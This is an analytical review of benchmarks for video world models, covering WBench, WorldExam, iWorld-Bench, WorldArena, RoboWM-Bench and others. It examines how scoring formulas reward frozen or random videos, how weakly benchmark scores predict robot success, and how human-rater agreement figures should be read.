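Ying and colleagues do this in WBench, where more than half of the turns are navigation commands: forward, back, left, right, and rotations of the view. Each command exists as a sentence, a camera path and a key press, so that every model gets it in its own format. For each turn, the scorer builds a reference path in the commanded direction, with the same length as the movement in the video. It then calculates a position error and a rotation error, both capped at 1. The score for a case, before scaling to 100, is

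$$\text{Score} = \frac{1}{2}\left[\left(1 - \frac{E_{\text{position}} + E_{\text{rotation}}}{2}\right) + C\right]$$

*C* measures whether repeated or opposite commands produce matching movements. If a case has no such commands, *C* is 1.

The formula can give high scores to models that ignore commands. If every command in a case is a straight movement and the model returns a frozen video, the score is at least 75 out of 100. The position error is at most 1, the rotation error is 0 because the camera was not told to turn and did not, and *C* is 1 because all the turns are identical. A model that moved steadily backwards at every forward command would also get at least 75. A frozen video loses more points on rotation commands, but its score never falls below 50.

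This probably explains why the published navigation scores range narrowly, from 63.1 to 87.5. In one four-turn case, HunyuanVideo 1.5 turned the wrong way twice, yet its average of 71.8 is the second highest among text-driven models. The ranking may still be right, but testers should publish the accuracy part separately from *C*.

Yang and colleagues use a stricter formula in WorldExam. Each camera case strings together one to three movements. With a position error *e* and a rotation error *r* in degrees, the score is

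$$S = 100\sqrt{\max\left(0, 1 - \frac{e}{0.5}\right)\max\left(0, 1 - \frac{r}{15}\right)}$$

An error of 0.1 in position and 3° in rotation gives a score of √(0.8 × 0.8) = 0.8, or 80 out of 100. The score multiplies the two parts, so a total failure on either gives zero. For models that take key presses or text as input, a movement in the wrong direction gets the maximum error, and so does a rotation of less than 5°.

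A frozen video therefore scores zero on a single command, but it can score higher on a mixed one. For example, the command might be "move forward, then pan right", with half the video for each movement. The frozen video's position error is at its maximum in the first half and zero in the second, and its rotation error is the reverse. Each error averages half its maximum, so the video scores 50. Scoring each movement separately and then averaging the scores would give it zero.

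### Which kind of control fails most

*iWorld-Bench* (Fang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) uses one action format for models with different controls. The camera can move along two axes and rotate about two more, and on each axis it can go one way, the other way or not at all, which gives 3⁴ = 81 combinations. Each combination has a single code, which a dictionary translates into a sentence, a key-style signal or camera parameters.

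The codes also define four levels of difficulty, based on how many axes move at once. The first level has 9 actions (including standing still), the second has 24, the third 32 and the fourth 16, with 1,000 tasks per level. Another 200 tasks test memory, and 700 test models on recorded camera paths.

The table compares control types across the three benchmarks on a scale from 0 to 100. The averages for WorldExam and iWorld-Bench come from the published scores of the individual models, and the number of models is in brackets.

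| Benchmark | Text | Camera path | Keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| WBench, navigation | 67.6 (9) | 76.0 (5) | 77.7 (6) |
| WorldExam, camera control | 51.8 (7) | 62.8 (6) | 64.1 (7) |
| iWorld-Bench, trajectory accuracy | 62.8 (5) | 63.6 (7) | 72.4 (2) |

Text control comes last in all three, even in WorldExam, where text-driven models face an easier test. Their prompts don't say how long each movement should last, so the scorer uses the video to find where one movement ends and the next begins.

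The gap between camera-path and key-driven models means little, partly because the benchmarks classify the same models differently. WBench classifies HY-World 1.5 as a camera-path model, while iWorld-Bench classifies it as key-driven. Both classify YUME 1.5 as text-driven, but WorldExam classifies it as key-driven.

Scores also differ more within a group than between groups. In WorldExam, camera-path models range from 18.5 (FantasyWorld) to 97.3 (NeoVerse). The two best models build a 3D version of the scene and redraw it from the new viewpoint, while the two worst feed the camera path to the network as learned features.

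A model's score can also depend on the kind of command. In iWorld-Bench, the camera-path model AC3D has one of the lowest accuracies on coded actions (0.579) but leads the seven models tested on recorded camera paths (0.91). Fang and colleagues conclude that training for camera control improves path following, and name AC3D as an example. But on coded actions, AC3D is slightly less accurate than CogVideoX (0.595), the model it was built from. A tester should use commands like those the model will receive in practice.

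How well a model follows actions does not predict the quality of its video. Across the 20 models in WBench, navigation scores had almost no correlation with video quality (−0.12) or physics (−0.15).

### Going there and back

A round trip tests control and memory together. The camera moves away and returns, and the final view should match the first. In WorldExam, the camera-path models NeoVerse and InSpatio-World returned to the starting point every time. The best key-driven model returned in 86% of cases, and the best text-driven model, Hailuo 2.3, returned in 50.5%.

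A frozen video can pass this test. For a rotation, Yang and colleagues count the return as successful if the camera comes back to within 5° of its starting direction, and a camera that never turned meets that condition.

Ying and colleagues publish a second version of their round-trip score that also checks whether the view changed along the way. This check lowers the average score from 84.5 to 69.2 for camera-path models and from 75.3 to 70.9 for text-driven models. InSpatio-World's score drops the most among the camera-path models, from 93.8 to 66.5. Only 26% of its clips in WBench contain clear movement.

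### Moving a character, and what the world does in return

Recovering a character's path takes more steps. Yang and colleagues track the character, place the tracked pixels in a 3D reconstruction and use the ground to work out which directions are horizontal. "Forward" means the direction the camera points at the start.

WorldExam then tests whether the surroundings react. The command might be only "move forward", with stairs, a loose box or another person in the way, and the model has to infer what should happen. On terrain, the scorer checks whether the character rises and falls with the ground. For the other reactions, a judge model goes through a checklist for each case. The table shows scores out of 100 for both key-driven models and three of the seven text-driven ones.

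| Model | Control | Moving the character | Terrain | Objects | Other people or animals | Physical processes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LingBot-World | Keys | 55.5 | 24.3 | 25.9 | 60.4 | 33.4 |
| WorldPlay | Keys | 49.8 | 27.5 | 33.8 | 51.4 | 26.9 |
| Veo 3.1 | Text | 37.3 | 44.7 | 76.0 | 85.1 | 61.8 |
| Hailuo 2.3 | Text | 36.5 | 61.6 | 67.0 | 72.5 | 63.8 |
| Kling 2.5 | Text | 28.4 | 36.0 | 27.7 | 66.8 | 32.0 |

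The key-driven models move the character more accurately, but the world around it often doesn't respond. For example, a box doesn't move, or the character walks through it. Most text-driven models show the opposite pattern, with Kling 2.5 as the exception. Only two key-driven models were tested, so the pattern may not hold for key control in general.

Text-driven models score higher on terrain than on character movement, even though a terrain clip scores zero if the character goes the wrong way. This is probably because terrain cases use a single command, while movement cases can include several in a row.

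WBench also tests three kinds of command that keys can't express: character actions, scene changes and viewpoint switches. The nine text-driven models averaged 59.4, 62.9 and 30.7 on them, respectively. Ying and colleagues call viewpoint switching the hardest task, but part of the difference comes from the scoring. For actions and scene changes, a judge asks five yes-or-no questions, and each yes earns a fifth of the points. A viewpoint switch earns nothing unless it passes all three of its checks.

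### Why WorldArena's Action Following measures variety

WorldArena's Action Following metric, which scores how much a model's videos differ when only the instruction changes, avoids recovering any action. Shang and colleagues turn each of the three videos into a list of numbers, *f*, with the CLIP network and average the dissimilarity over the three pairs:

$$S = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{i<j}\left(1 - \cos(f_i, f_j)\right)$$

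If the three similarities are 0.95, 0.90 and 0.94, the score is (0.05 + 0.10 + 0.06)/3, or 0.07. The formula doesn't use the instructions, so wrong movements count as much as right ones, and random differences between clips raise the score too.

| Model | Action Following | Instruction following | Closeness to the recorded arm path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos-Predict 2.5 (text) | 0.1418 | 0.2664 | 0.0816 |
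| GigaWorld-0 | 0.1134 | 0.6156 | 0.1552 |
| Veo 3.1 | 0.0852 | 0.9328 | 0.1231 |
| IRASim | 0.0526 | 0.6604 | 0.3639 |
| CtrlWorld | 0.0210 | 0.7272 | 0.4766 |
| CogVideoX | 0.0076 | 0.7268 | 0.3526 |

Across all 14 models, Action Following has a rank correlation of only 0.13 with instruction following and −0.32 with closeness to the recorded arm path. Neither correlation is clearly different from zero with so few models, but a metric of action following should have a strong positive correlation with at least one of these two measures.

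A low score is also hard to interpret. CogVideoX may have failed by making nearly the same video for all three instructions. But three correct videos of one robot arm at one table would also have similar CLIP embeddings, because the background fills most of the picture.

This problem has little effect on WorldArena's overall score, which averages 16 metrics. Cosmos's lead over CtrlWorld on Action Following accounts for about 0.8 points out of 100 in that score. But the Action Following metric could mislead readers who check it alone to learn how well a model follows actions.

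### Actions that should fail

Most action tests contain only actions that succeed. Li and colleagues based their instructions on real videos, so each describes something that happened. Ying and colleagues had annotators choose commands that were physically possible in the scene. A model that shows every attempt succeeding can get a perfect score on tests like these.

WorldExam is a partial exception, because some of its characters walk into rigid objects that should stop them. A score based only on the recovered path would be higher if the character walked through the object, so these cases also need a check of whether the object stopped the character.

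A robotics team needs a world model to predict failed actions as well as successful ones. Suppose a control program picks up a cup in 40% of real attempts, but the model shows half of the failures as successes. The program then appears to succeed 70% of the time. A better program that really succeeds 80% of the time appears to reach 90%, so the gap between the two shrinks from 40 percentage points to 20.

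The model can also rank programs in the wrong order if it turns near misses into successes more often than wide misses. Suppose program A succeeds half the time and narrowly misses otherwise, and the model shows 80% of those misses as successes. A then appears to succeed 90% of the time. Program B succeeds 70% of the time and misses widely otherwise, and the model shows only 10% of those misses as successes, so B appears to succeed 73% of the time. The team would pick A, the worse program.

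There is some evidence that world models overstate how often a robot's actions succeed. Shang and colleagues ran five versions of a robot control program inside two world models, and success rates were higher in both than in the physics simulator. They suggest that the models partly overfitted to successful examples. The judge may also have raised the rates, because it was prompted to compare each video with a successful recording and to tolerate deformed objects. *MiraBench*, the suite for robot videos, includes actions that should fail.

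### Designing an action test

A team can build its own test from one first frame and several commands. For the cup, four commands would be enough: push it left, push it right, stop two centimetres short of it, and close the gripper beside it. Since the first frame never changes, any systematic difference between the videos must come from the command.

The scorer next recovers the action from each video. For a robot arm, this takes a tracker or an inverse dynamics model, which estimates the commands that would produce a given video. The scorer then checks which of the four commands is closest to the recovered one. A model whose videos don't depend on the commands will match the correct one 25% of the time, even if its videos vary widely at random. A model that swaps left and right will fail on both of those commands, though it would get full credit on Action Following.

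The method that recovers actions from video should be checked on real or simulated footage where the commands are known. If its estimate of the gripper's position is off by three centimetres there, it can't distinguish a push from a stop two centimetres short of the object. The commands being compared should move the gripper to positions that differ by more than that error.

The video may show the arm stopping short, exactly as commanded, while the cup falls anyway. Recovering the arm's movement misses this error, but a separate check of the outcome catches it. That check works best when about half of the commands should fail. The tester can then publish two rates: how often the video shows success when the action should succeed, and how often it shows failure when the action should fail. A model that always shows success scores 100% on the first and 0% on the second.

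## Testing whether a world model is useful to a robot

A robotics team usually wants a world model for one of three jobs. The model can make extra training data for a policy, the program that turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements. It can replace the simulator or the real robot when the team compares policies. It can also plan, by predicting a video of the task that software then converts into movements. Testing a model on any of these jobs means also running a policy, a simulator or a robot. This takes much more work than scoring clips, so the samples tend to be small.

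### WorldArena's 16 video metrics

WorldArena tests models on all three jobs and also scores the videos themselves. Its scenes come from RoboTwin 2.0, a simulator in which a two-armed robot performs 50 tasks, such as pressing a bell or repositioning a bottle. Shang and colleagues trained the models on 2,000 of its videos, using public training code, and kept another 500 for testing. Four of the 16 metrics compare the generated video with the simulator's recording.

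| Group | Needs the recording | Doesn't need it |
|---|---|---|
| Visual quality | JEPA similarity | Image quality, aesthetic quality |
| Motion quality | – | Dynamic degree, flow score, motion smoothness |
| Content consistency | – | Subject, background and photometric consistency |
| Physics adherence | Trajectory accuracy | Interaction quality |
| 3D accuracy | Depth accuracy | Perspectivity |
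| Controllability | Semantic alignment | Instruction following, Action Following |

Several metrics in the last column come from VBench, and the three consistency metrics penalize nearly still clips. JEPA similarity compares the set of generated videos with the set of recordings, as FVD does, so it can't detect a model that swaps left and right. Semantic alignment compares a written description of each generated video with a written description of the matching recording. It barely separates the models, since 13 of the 14 score between 0.85 and 0.90.

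The overall score, EWMScore, is the plain average of the 16 metrics on a scale from 0 to 100. The two physics metrics make up 12.5% of it. Dynamic degree and flow score together count for as much, although both simply rise with the amount of movement in a clip, and extra movement doesn't help a robot press a bell. Averaging the published metric scores puts Wan 2.6 first with 61.9, ahead of CtrlWorld with 59.7 and Veo 3.1 with 58.9. Wan 2.6 gains 3.4 points over CtrlWorld from the three motion metrics, which is more than its lead.

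The two physics metrics also rank models differently. For interaction quality, a judge model rates from 1 to 5 whether contact, friction and force look right. For trajectory accuracy, software tracks the robot arm and compares its path with the recorded one. Veo 3.1 has the highest interaction quality of the 14 models, 0.7872, but a trajectory accuracy of only 0.1231. CtrlWorld has a lower interaction quality, 0.6212, but a higher trajectory accuracy, 0.4766. Across all 14 models, the rank correlation between the two metrics is 0.40.

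Neither metric is a pure test of physics. An arm that pushes a cup realistically but takes a different route scores lower on trajectory accuracy, and the path comparison doesn't include the cup. Trajectory accuracy also favors models whose errors vary between clips, because it depends on the reciprocal of the path error. For example, one model's path error might be 0.03 in one clip and 0.30 in another, while a second model's is 0.06 in both. With WorldArena's scaling, the first model's average score is 0.45 and the second's is 0.41, although the first model's average error is almost three times as large.

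### Do better videos make a more useful model?

To test world models as a source of training data, Shang and colleagues had each one generate 25 attempts at a task. An inverse dynamics model supplied the actions, and the team trained the π0.5 policy on the resulting data. In the planning test, a world model and an inverse dynamics model together produce actions that the simulator carries out. The table shows success rates for six models on two tasks, with EWMScores calculated from the published metrics.

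| Model | EWMScore | Data: bottle | Data: bell | Planning: bottle | Planning: bell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WoW | 54.9 | 45% | 71% | 20% | 21% |
| Wan 2.2 | 54.5 | 15% | 41% | 12% | 20% |
| TesserAct | 53.2 | 1% | 35% | 1% | 35% |
| RoboMaster | 51.8 | 7% | 68% | 8% | 20% |
| Vidar | 51.6 | 13% | 53% | 2% | 19% |
| Genie Envisioner | 43.6 | 7% | 21% | 10% | 20% |
| π0.5 trained on real data | – | 77% | 66% | 77% | 66% |

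EWMScore correlates at 0.825 with human ratings of the videos, 0.600 with the data results and 0.360 with the planning results. Shang and colleagues conclude that realistic-looking video doesn't bring proportional gains on robot tasks.

That conclusion is plausible, but the last two correlations are weak evidence for it. Both come from the six models in the table, and with six points a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval is roughly −0.4 to 0.95 for the data results and −0.6 to 0.9 for planning. Both correlations also depend heavily on Genie Envisioner, whose EWMScore is 8 points below the next-lowest model's. Without it, the correlation falls to 0.32 for data and rises to 0.83 for planning, which makes planning the higher of the two.

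The six models also cover a narrow range. The inverse dynamics model takes the world model's internal features as input, and closed models such as Veo 3.1 and Wan 2.6 don't expose these, so the test left out the models with the best-looking videos.

On the bottle task, the best planner succeeded 20% of the time, compared with 77% for the policy trained on real data. On the bell task, five of the six planners scored between 19% and 21%, so that task hardly separates them. The policies trained on WoW's and RoboMaster's data scored 5 and 2 points higher on the bell task than the policy trained on real data. But each rate comes from 100 attempts, so both leads are smaller than the standard error of the difference, which is about 6.5 points.

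### What WorldArena 2.0 adds

*WorldArena 2.0* (Jin, Li and colleagues, May 2026) added touch sensing, a new use for the world model, and two more robots to the suite. It also renamed Action Following "Action Response Sensitivity", which describes it better.

An added module makes a video model predict the readings of a touch sensor as well as the picture. The robot is tested on plugging in an HDMI cable and lifting a bottle. With Wan 2.2 as the world model, it plugged in the cable in all ten trials but never lifted the bottle. A standard policy with touch input succeeded in 20% of the cable trials and 80% of the bottle trials. Both average 50%, which hides the difference between them. More accurate predictions of the touch images didn't always mean more success at the task, either. Genie Envisioner's were closer to the true images than Vidar's on one of the two image measures, but it never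 plugged in the cable, while Vidar did so in 70% of trials.

The world models now serve as practice environments for reinforcement learning, in which a policy improves by trial and error. The policy acts, the world model shows the result, a reward model scores it, and training favours the actions that scored better. The researchers then test the improved policy in the ordinary simulator. The table shows success rates for three of the seven world models, using a reward model trained on simulator data.

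| Where the policy practised | Click bell | Adjust bottle |
|---|---|---|
| No practice | 43.75% | 55.08% |
| iVideoGPT | 52.53% | 56.25% |
| CtrlWorld | 69.53% | 70.70% |
| WoVR | 75.00% | 67.19% |
| The simulator itself | 87.30% | 78.90% |

Practice in a world model helped in every case, and CtrlWorld and WoVR stayed ahead when Jin and colleagues switched to two other reward models. The reported gains are probably a little too large, because each figure is the best result from several stages of training, chosen on the same episodes that produce the score. Each policy also had only one training run. Choosing the best stage could by itself account for the smallest gains, such as iVideoGPT's 1.2 points on the bottle task.

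The extension to other robots repeats the data and planning tests on a simulated one-armed robot and a real two-armed one. The real robot's tasks were pouring water and wiping a table. Of the 24 combinations of model, test and task, 14 had no successes in ten trials. A model with a true success rate of 25% would fail all ten about 6% of the time, so a zero doesn't prove that a model is useless. The rank correlation between results in RoboTwin and on the real robot was 0.35 for six models, which is too uncertain to show whether the simulator predicts real performance.

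In the appendix of WorldArena 2.0, Jin and colleagues fed the true future frames of the bottle task to the program that converts predictions into actions. It succeeded 66% of the time, compared with 32% with no future frames and 33% with shuffled ones. So even perfect predictions would not give a planning score near 100%. The planners in the earlier table all scored 20% or less on this task, below the result with no prediction. This suggests that poor predictions can be worse than none, though the comparison is rough because each world model has its own converter.

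### Turning a finished video into robot actions

Another way to test a video is to have a robot copy the actions it shows. The test needs only the finished clip, so it works for closed models too. RoboWM-Bench runs it in a simulator, and WoW-World-Eval uses a real robot.

In RoboWM-Bench, the model receives a task and a picture of a scene, and generates a video of either a human hand or a robot arm doing the task. If the video shows a hand, software reconstructs the finger positions in 3D and places the robot's gripper midway between the tips of the thumb and index finger. If it shows an arm, an inverse dynamics model estimates the joint movements between consecutive frames. A simulator then carries out the actions in a copy of the original scene and checks each step, such as touching, lifting and placing the object. An attempt succeeds only if it passes every step.

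Four of the tasks exist in both versions: picking up an object, pushing a button, putting something on a plate and putting something in a drawer. Averaging the published success rates over these four gives:

| Model | Human-hand video | Robot-arm video |
|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.6 | 83% | 20% |
| Veo 3.1 | 66% | 13% |
| Wan 2.2 | 53% | 3% |
| Cosmos-Predict 2.5 | 22% | 8% |
| Cosmos-Predict 2.5, fine-tuned | – | 43% |

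Generated human hands usually keep their shape, while generated robot arms often bend or stretch. *RoboWM-Bench* attributes this gap mainly to training footage, which contains far more people than robots. Fine-tuning on 50 recordings per task raised Cosmos's score from 8% to 43%, which supports that explanation.

The step scores show where attempts fail. On the plate task, attempts based on Veo 3.1's hand videos touched the object every time, lifted it 70% of the time and placed it 30% of the time. Some failures look plausible in the video. In one clip, the fingers only brush the object, yet it rises with the hand, and the simulated gripper that copies this motion leaves the object on the table. The same videos received nearly full marks on PAI-Bench, a suite that scores how plausible a video looks.

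The conversion software could also cause an attempt to fail. To check this, RoboWM-Bench filmed successful real attempts and ran the videos through the same steps. The simulator reproduced the success for 97.1% of the hand videos and 95.7% of the arm videos. The arm-video rate was only 71.4% when the inverse dynamics model was trained on real recordings alone, without first training on simulated movements. RoboWM-Bench also replayed ten successful and ten failed real attempts per task in the simulator, and the outcomes matched.

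These checks used footage of real arms. An inverse dynamics model trained only on real arms may infer the wrong actions from a generated arm with an unnaturally bent elbow, so some of the low robot scores may reflect errors in converting video to actions. The test also misses mistakes in the rest of the picture. The simulator supplies its own cup, so a video in which the arm moves correctly but the cup melts can pass. A melted cup is acceptable for planning, where only the movements matter, but it is a serious error if a policy has to react to the predicted pictures.

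*Wow, wo, val! A Comprehensive Embodied World Model Evaluation Turing Test* (Fan, Chi and colleagues, 2026) presents WoW-World-Eval, which has 609 samples of robot manipulation and 22 metrics covering video quality, understanding of the instruction, physics and planning. The physics score again rewards models that do little. It averages 12 measurements, two of which check only that the camera is steady, and it compares the arm, the object and the background from frame to frame. Kling has the best physics score, 68.02 out of 100, but it scores 0.25 for doing the requested steps in order, and in one example its video stays still. Planning is the weakest area for every model. On 25 long tasks, the best model scored 17.27 for completing the right steps.

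Fan and colleagues then took nine tasks to a real robot, again with an inverse dynamics model to recover the actions.

| Model | Overall benchmark score | Success on the real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Hailuo | 52.55 | 2.47% |
| WoW-cosmos2 | 50.74 | 18.52% |
| WoW-wan | 47.66 | 40.74% |
| Cosmos-Predict2 | 44.40 | 8.64% |
| Cosmos-Predict1 | 41.93 | 0% |
| Wan 2.1 | 41.18 | 0% |
| CogVideoX 1.5 | 40.12 | 0% |
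| Kling | 37.93 | 9.88% |

Fan and colleagues say the success rates correlate with the benchmark scores, but the correlation in the table is only 0.37 over eight models. The model with the best overall score succeeded less often than the one with the worst. All the rates are multiples of 1/81, which suggests 81 attempts per model, so Hailuo's 2.47% would be two successes.

The two models that did best on the robot are versions of WoW. Largely the same team made WoW, the benchmark and the inverse dynamics model, and the nine tasks come from that team's robot data. WoW's lead may partly reflect training on similar footage, so a tester with a different robot may get a different ranking.

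### Scoring world models as policy testers

Replacing the real robot in policy comparisons is the hardest of the three jobs because it requires a closed loop. The policy receives a generated frame and chooses an action, the world model generates the next frames, and the cycle repeats until the task ends. A small error in one frame can change the policy's next action and therefore the outcome of the task.

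Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GigaWorld-1*, introduce WMBench, which compares such runs with real ones. It contains 2,989 real robot recordings from eight tasks, about half made by human operators and half by policies that sometimes failed. The team also sampled 324,000 generated segments from more than 100 entries to a public challenge. A complete attempt chains 20 to 30 segments together, so the sample amounts to between 11,000 and 16,000 attempts. Three people scored each attempt from 0 to 3:

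| Score | Same outcome as the real robot? | Video quality |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Yes | High |
| 2 | Yes | Low |
| 1 | No | High |
| 0 | No | Low |

Averaging these scores mixes outcome accuracy with video quality, which a robotics team needs to keep apart. A model that always shows the right outcome in poor-quality video averages 2, and so does a model with clean video that is right only half the time, since (3 + 1)/2 = 2. The first is excellent for testing robot policies, while the second may be no better than a coin toss. Testers should publish the share of correct outcomes separately.

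Ma and colleagues used these human scores to find out which automatic metrics, most of them from WorldArena, identify good policy testers. Subject consistency had a correlation of 0.88 with the human score, perspectivity 0.86 and instruction following 0.84. Interaction quality, the half of WorldArena's physics group scored by a judge model, had −0.11, and background consistency had −0.45. The high correlations of the visual metrics are partly due to video quality being part of the human score. The result for interaction quality is more useful because it gives a reason to distrust a judge model's ratings of contact and force when choosing a policy tester.

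Ma and colleagues attribute the negative correlations for background and photometric consistency to still videos, which keep a scene stable while ignoring every action. This is odd, because WorldArena penalizes still clips in both metrics. The penalty may be too weak.

Their tests of long videos are more convincing. They had several models continue a robot scene for 40 seconds and measured FVD in eight-second intervals. In the first interval, LTX-Video had the worst score of five general video models (217) and Wan 2.2 the best (169). In the last interval, LTX-Video was best (261) and Wan 2.2 was third (300). A ranking based on short clips can therefore be wrong for a policy that needs half a minute to finish its task.

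GigaWorld-1 is also the name of the team's own model, for which the paper's introduction reports a 14.9% improvement in "evaluator-alignment metrics". That figure compares averages of six automatic metrics, 0.6834 for GigaWorld-1 and 0.5948 for Wan 2.2, rather than how often each model agrees with the real robot. The six include semantic alignment, whose correlation with the human score was only 0.11, and leave out perspectivity and instruction following. In a separate closed-loop comparison on four tasks, GigaWorld-1's success rates were closer to the real ones than those of the challenge entries, which often overestimated success.

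### Agreement on success rates

The most direct way to test whether a world model can evaluate robot policies is to compare the policies' success rates in the model with those on the robot. Results for the same world model can differ widely between studies. When Shang and colleagues ran five versions of π0.5 inside CtrlWorld, the success rates correlated strongly with those in a simulator. But *ProWorld* (2026), which compared world models with a real robot on 12 combinations of policy and task, found a correlation of only 0.33 for CtrlWorld. One likely reason for the difference is that Shang and colleagues had trained CtrlWorld on footage from the same simulator they used as the reference. In *ProWorld*'s comparison, NVIDIA's Cosmos 3 Nano reached 0.67 and the paper's own model 0.95.

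A world model's predictions can also correlate highly with real results and still be biased. Before its training included failed attempts, ProWorld's model predicted success rates that had a correlation of 0.93 with the real ones. The fitted line was y = 0.76x + 18.41, so a policy that never succeeds on the real robot would appear to succeed about 18% of the time. Adding failed attempts to the training data lowered that to about 11%, but the correlation rose only to 0.95. The average error in percentage points is therefore worth reporting alongside the correlation.

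Some of the best published agreement between real and predicted success rates comes from an easier test, in which the world model receives the first frame of a real session and the policy's action sequence for that session. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) ran each of six policies in the same 90 real sessions and used GPT-5 to judge the generated videos. Real and predicted success rates had a correlation of 0.983 across the six policies. *DreamTrue* (2026) similarly supplied 240 action sequences and reduced the average error in success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 points, mainly because its model less often showed failed grasps as successes.

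When the actions are fixed in advance, the policy never sees the generated frames, so the model's errors can't affect the policy's actions. This is a good test of whether the model predicts the outcome of given actions, but it doesn't show that the model could replace the robot in a closed loop, where the policy has to choose its actions from generated frames.

### Agreement on how a policy fails

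A world model can match a policy's real success rate and still mislead a team that wants to improve the policy. Suppose a robot fails to put a cloth in a basket half the time because it drops the cloth. If the world model also shows a 50% failure rate, but because the robot reaches for the basket instead of the cloth, the team will work on the wrong problem.

*WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a world model predicts how robot policies fail. It runs the same policies from the same starting scenes in the world model and in a reference environment, either a simulator or a real humanoid robot. Annotators label each failure as one of planning, such as choosing the wrong object, or of execution, such as dropping the right one, and record the stage at which it happened. Across seven world models on RoboTwin tasks, the predicted frequencies of the two kinds of failure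 were off by an average of 15.9 to 33.5 percentage points, depending on the model. None of the models, not even the one that best tracked overall success rates, reliably showed which policies fail at which stage.

The third part of the test covers small changes to the scene that make a policy start to fail, such as moving the basket. Zhang and colleagues find pairs of nearby conditions where the policy's success rate in the simulator drops from one to the other, then check whether it also drops in the world model. If moving the basket cuts the success rate from 80% to 20% in the simulator but only from 85% to 75% in the world model, the world model gets the direction right but understates the drop by 50 points. On the RoboTwin pairs, 95.2% of the models' responses understated the change.

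A policy that fails as soon as the basket moves could therefore look ready for use. Before relying on a world model to test policies, a team can test a policy on the real robot with one object in five or six positions, repeat the test in the world model, and check whether success falls at the same positions.

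## Checking a benchmark's scores against people

Most benchmarks have no robot to check their scores against, so their developers compare the scores with the judgments of people who watched the same videos. Claims of agreement with people need careful reading. Deng, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Video Generation Model for the Embodied World*, present RBench, which scores robot videos generated from 650 image-prompt pairs. Their abstract mentions an evaluation of 25 models and a rank correlation of 0.96 with human evaluations, but the correlation covers only ten of those models.

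The table compares this claim with the claims made for five other benchmarks. The newest, *WorldPhy* (Chu, Zheng and colleagues, November 2026), tests physical plausibility on 300 robot tasks. A dash means the main results include no figure.

| Benchmark | What people rated | Ratings per video | Agreement between people | Automatic score against people | Compared over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhyGenBench | Physics, 0 to 3 | 3 | – | Rank correlation 0.81 | 512 videos |
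| WorldModelBench | Eight labels | 1.7 on average | 70% of pairs | Totals 4.1% too high on average | 14 models |
| RBench | Which of two videos is better | – | – | Rank correlation 0.96 | 10 models |
| Last Exam | Physics, 1 to 5 | 2 or more | 56.6% of pairs, counting ties | 51.6% of pairs, counting ties | 917 pairs of videos |
| *PhyGround* | Three general qualities and 2 to 4 laws, 1 to 5 | 2.3 on average | 73% of pairs, without ties | Averages off by 3.3% | Videos from 1 model |
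| WorldPhy | Seven yes-or-no criteria | About 1 | – | 73.7% of ratings | 1,400 ratings |

### What the raters did

RBench's 30 participants saw two videos of the same task side by side and chose the better one or a tie. This measures overall preference, and a participant could choose a video for its sharper picture, so the 0.96 doesn't show that RBench's physics checks match people's judgments of the physics. Meng and colleagues had their raters score physics separately from how well the clip matched the prompt. For example, the clip of the egg bouncing off a rock gets 0 for physics and 3 for matching the prompt.

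A benchmark can collect many labels from few votes. WorldModelBench's 67,000 labels come from 8,336 votes of eight labels each, on about 4,900 videos. That is an average of 1.7 votes per video, so at least three in ten videos have only one vote.

*PhyGround* recruited 459 people and gave each about 13 videos, whereas PhyGenBench's three raters each scored 512. *PhyGround* hid the models' names, shuffled the videos and put the expected outcome in every prompt, so raters knew what should happen. It then removed 107 people for signs of careless rating, such as giving everything the same score or disagreeing with other raters. Removing people for disagreement was bound to raise the agreement figures somewhat.

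In the same study, dropping 30% of the raters at random changed the models' scores by about 0.03 points on the five-point scale. With only 20 raters left, the scores changed by about 0.20 points. The bottom four of the eight models are within 0.13 points of each other, so 20 raters could put them in almost any order.

### What the human agreement rate implies

For the Last Exam, Gao and colleagues had ten annotators rate 320 of the videos, eight for each task. Of the 1,120 possible pairs of videos from the same task, they left out 203 because an annotator could not assess one of the videos. On the other 917, the measured physics score matched the reference annotator's ordering 51.58% of the time, and a second person matched it 56.60% of the time. Qwen3.6-27B, which was given 24 frames and produced a single physics score, matched it 43.40% of the time.

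These rates look low partly because a tie counts as a match only if both scorers call it. For example, two people might judge 100 pairs and both pick a winner in 65, choosing the same one in 49. They both call a tie in 8 pairs, and only one of them does in the other 27. They agree on 57% of all the pairs, but on 75% (49 of 65) if every pair that either person called a tie is left out. The 73% in *PhyGround* leaves out ties, so it doesn't show that its raters agreed more than the Last Exam's.

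Ties also lower the score expected from guessing. A scorer that randomly ordered every pair would be right on half of the pairs that the reference annotator ordered and wrong on all the tied ones. If the annotator tied a quarter of the pairs, guessing would score 37.5%, not far below the judge model's 43.40%. Developers should therefore publish the share of ties.

The human rate is often called a ceiling, but a good scorer can exceed it. Suppose that each pair of videos has a majority view, and that each person matches it with probability *p* and otherwise errs at random. Two people agree when both match the majority view or both miss it:

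$$A = p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

WorldModelBench's 70% agreement between voters implies that a single voter gives the majority view about 82% of the time (*p* ≈ 0.82). A scorer that always gave the majority view would therefore agree with a single voter more often than a second voter would. So a scorer that matches the human agreement rate may still have room to improve, and one that exceeds it isn't necessarily better than people at seeing physics errors.

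With more raters per video, the combined human rating gets closer to the majority view. Under the same assumptions, the majority vote of three people would match that view about 91% of the time. Scores on the Last Exam were checked against one person's rating, so even a perfect scorer would often have disagreed with it.

Gao and colleagues also had several people compare 160 pairs of videos directly and took the majority verdict on each. The measured score again agreed with people more often than the judge model did, matching 85 verdicts to the judge model's 73, but a difference of 12 pairs out of 160 could easily be chance. The larger test is better evidence for the measured score's advantage, although its 917 pairs are not independent, because each task has eight videos and each video appears in up to seven pairs.

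### Agreement over videos and over models

Raters agree much more on averages over many videos than on single videos. *PhyGround* split its raters into two random halves, and the halves' rankings of the eight models had an average rank correlation of 0.93. In the same ratings, two people who compared the same pair of videos agreed only 73% of the time. The first figure matters when choosing a model, and the second when using a scorer to pick the best of several clips.

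A correlation across models also depends on which models the developers include. RBench's automatic scores for its ten models range from 0.256 to 0.570, so most are easy to tell apart. The human and automatic rankings differ only by three swaps of adjacent models. But the top four models score within 0.019 of each other, and one of the swaps is between two of them.

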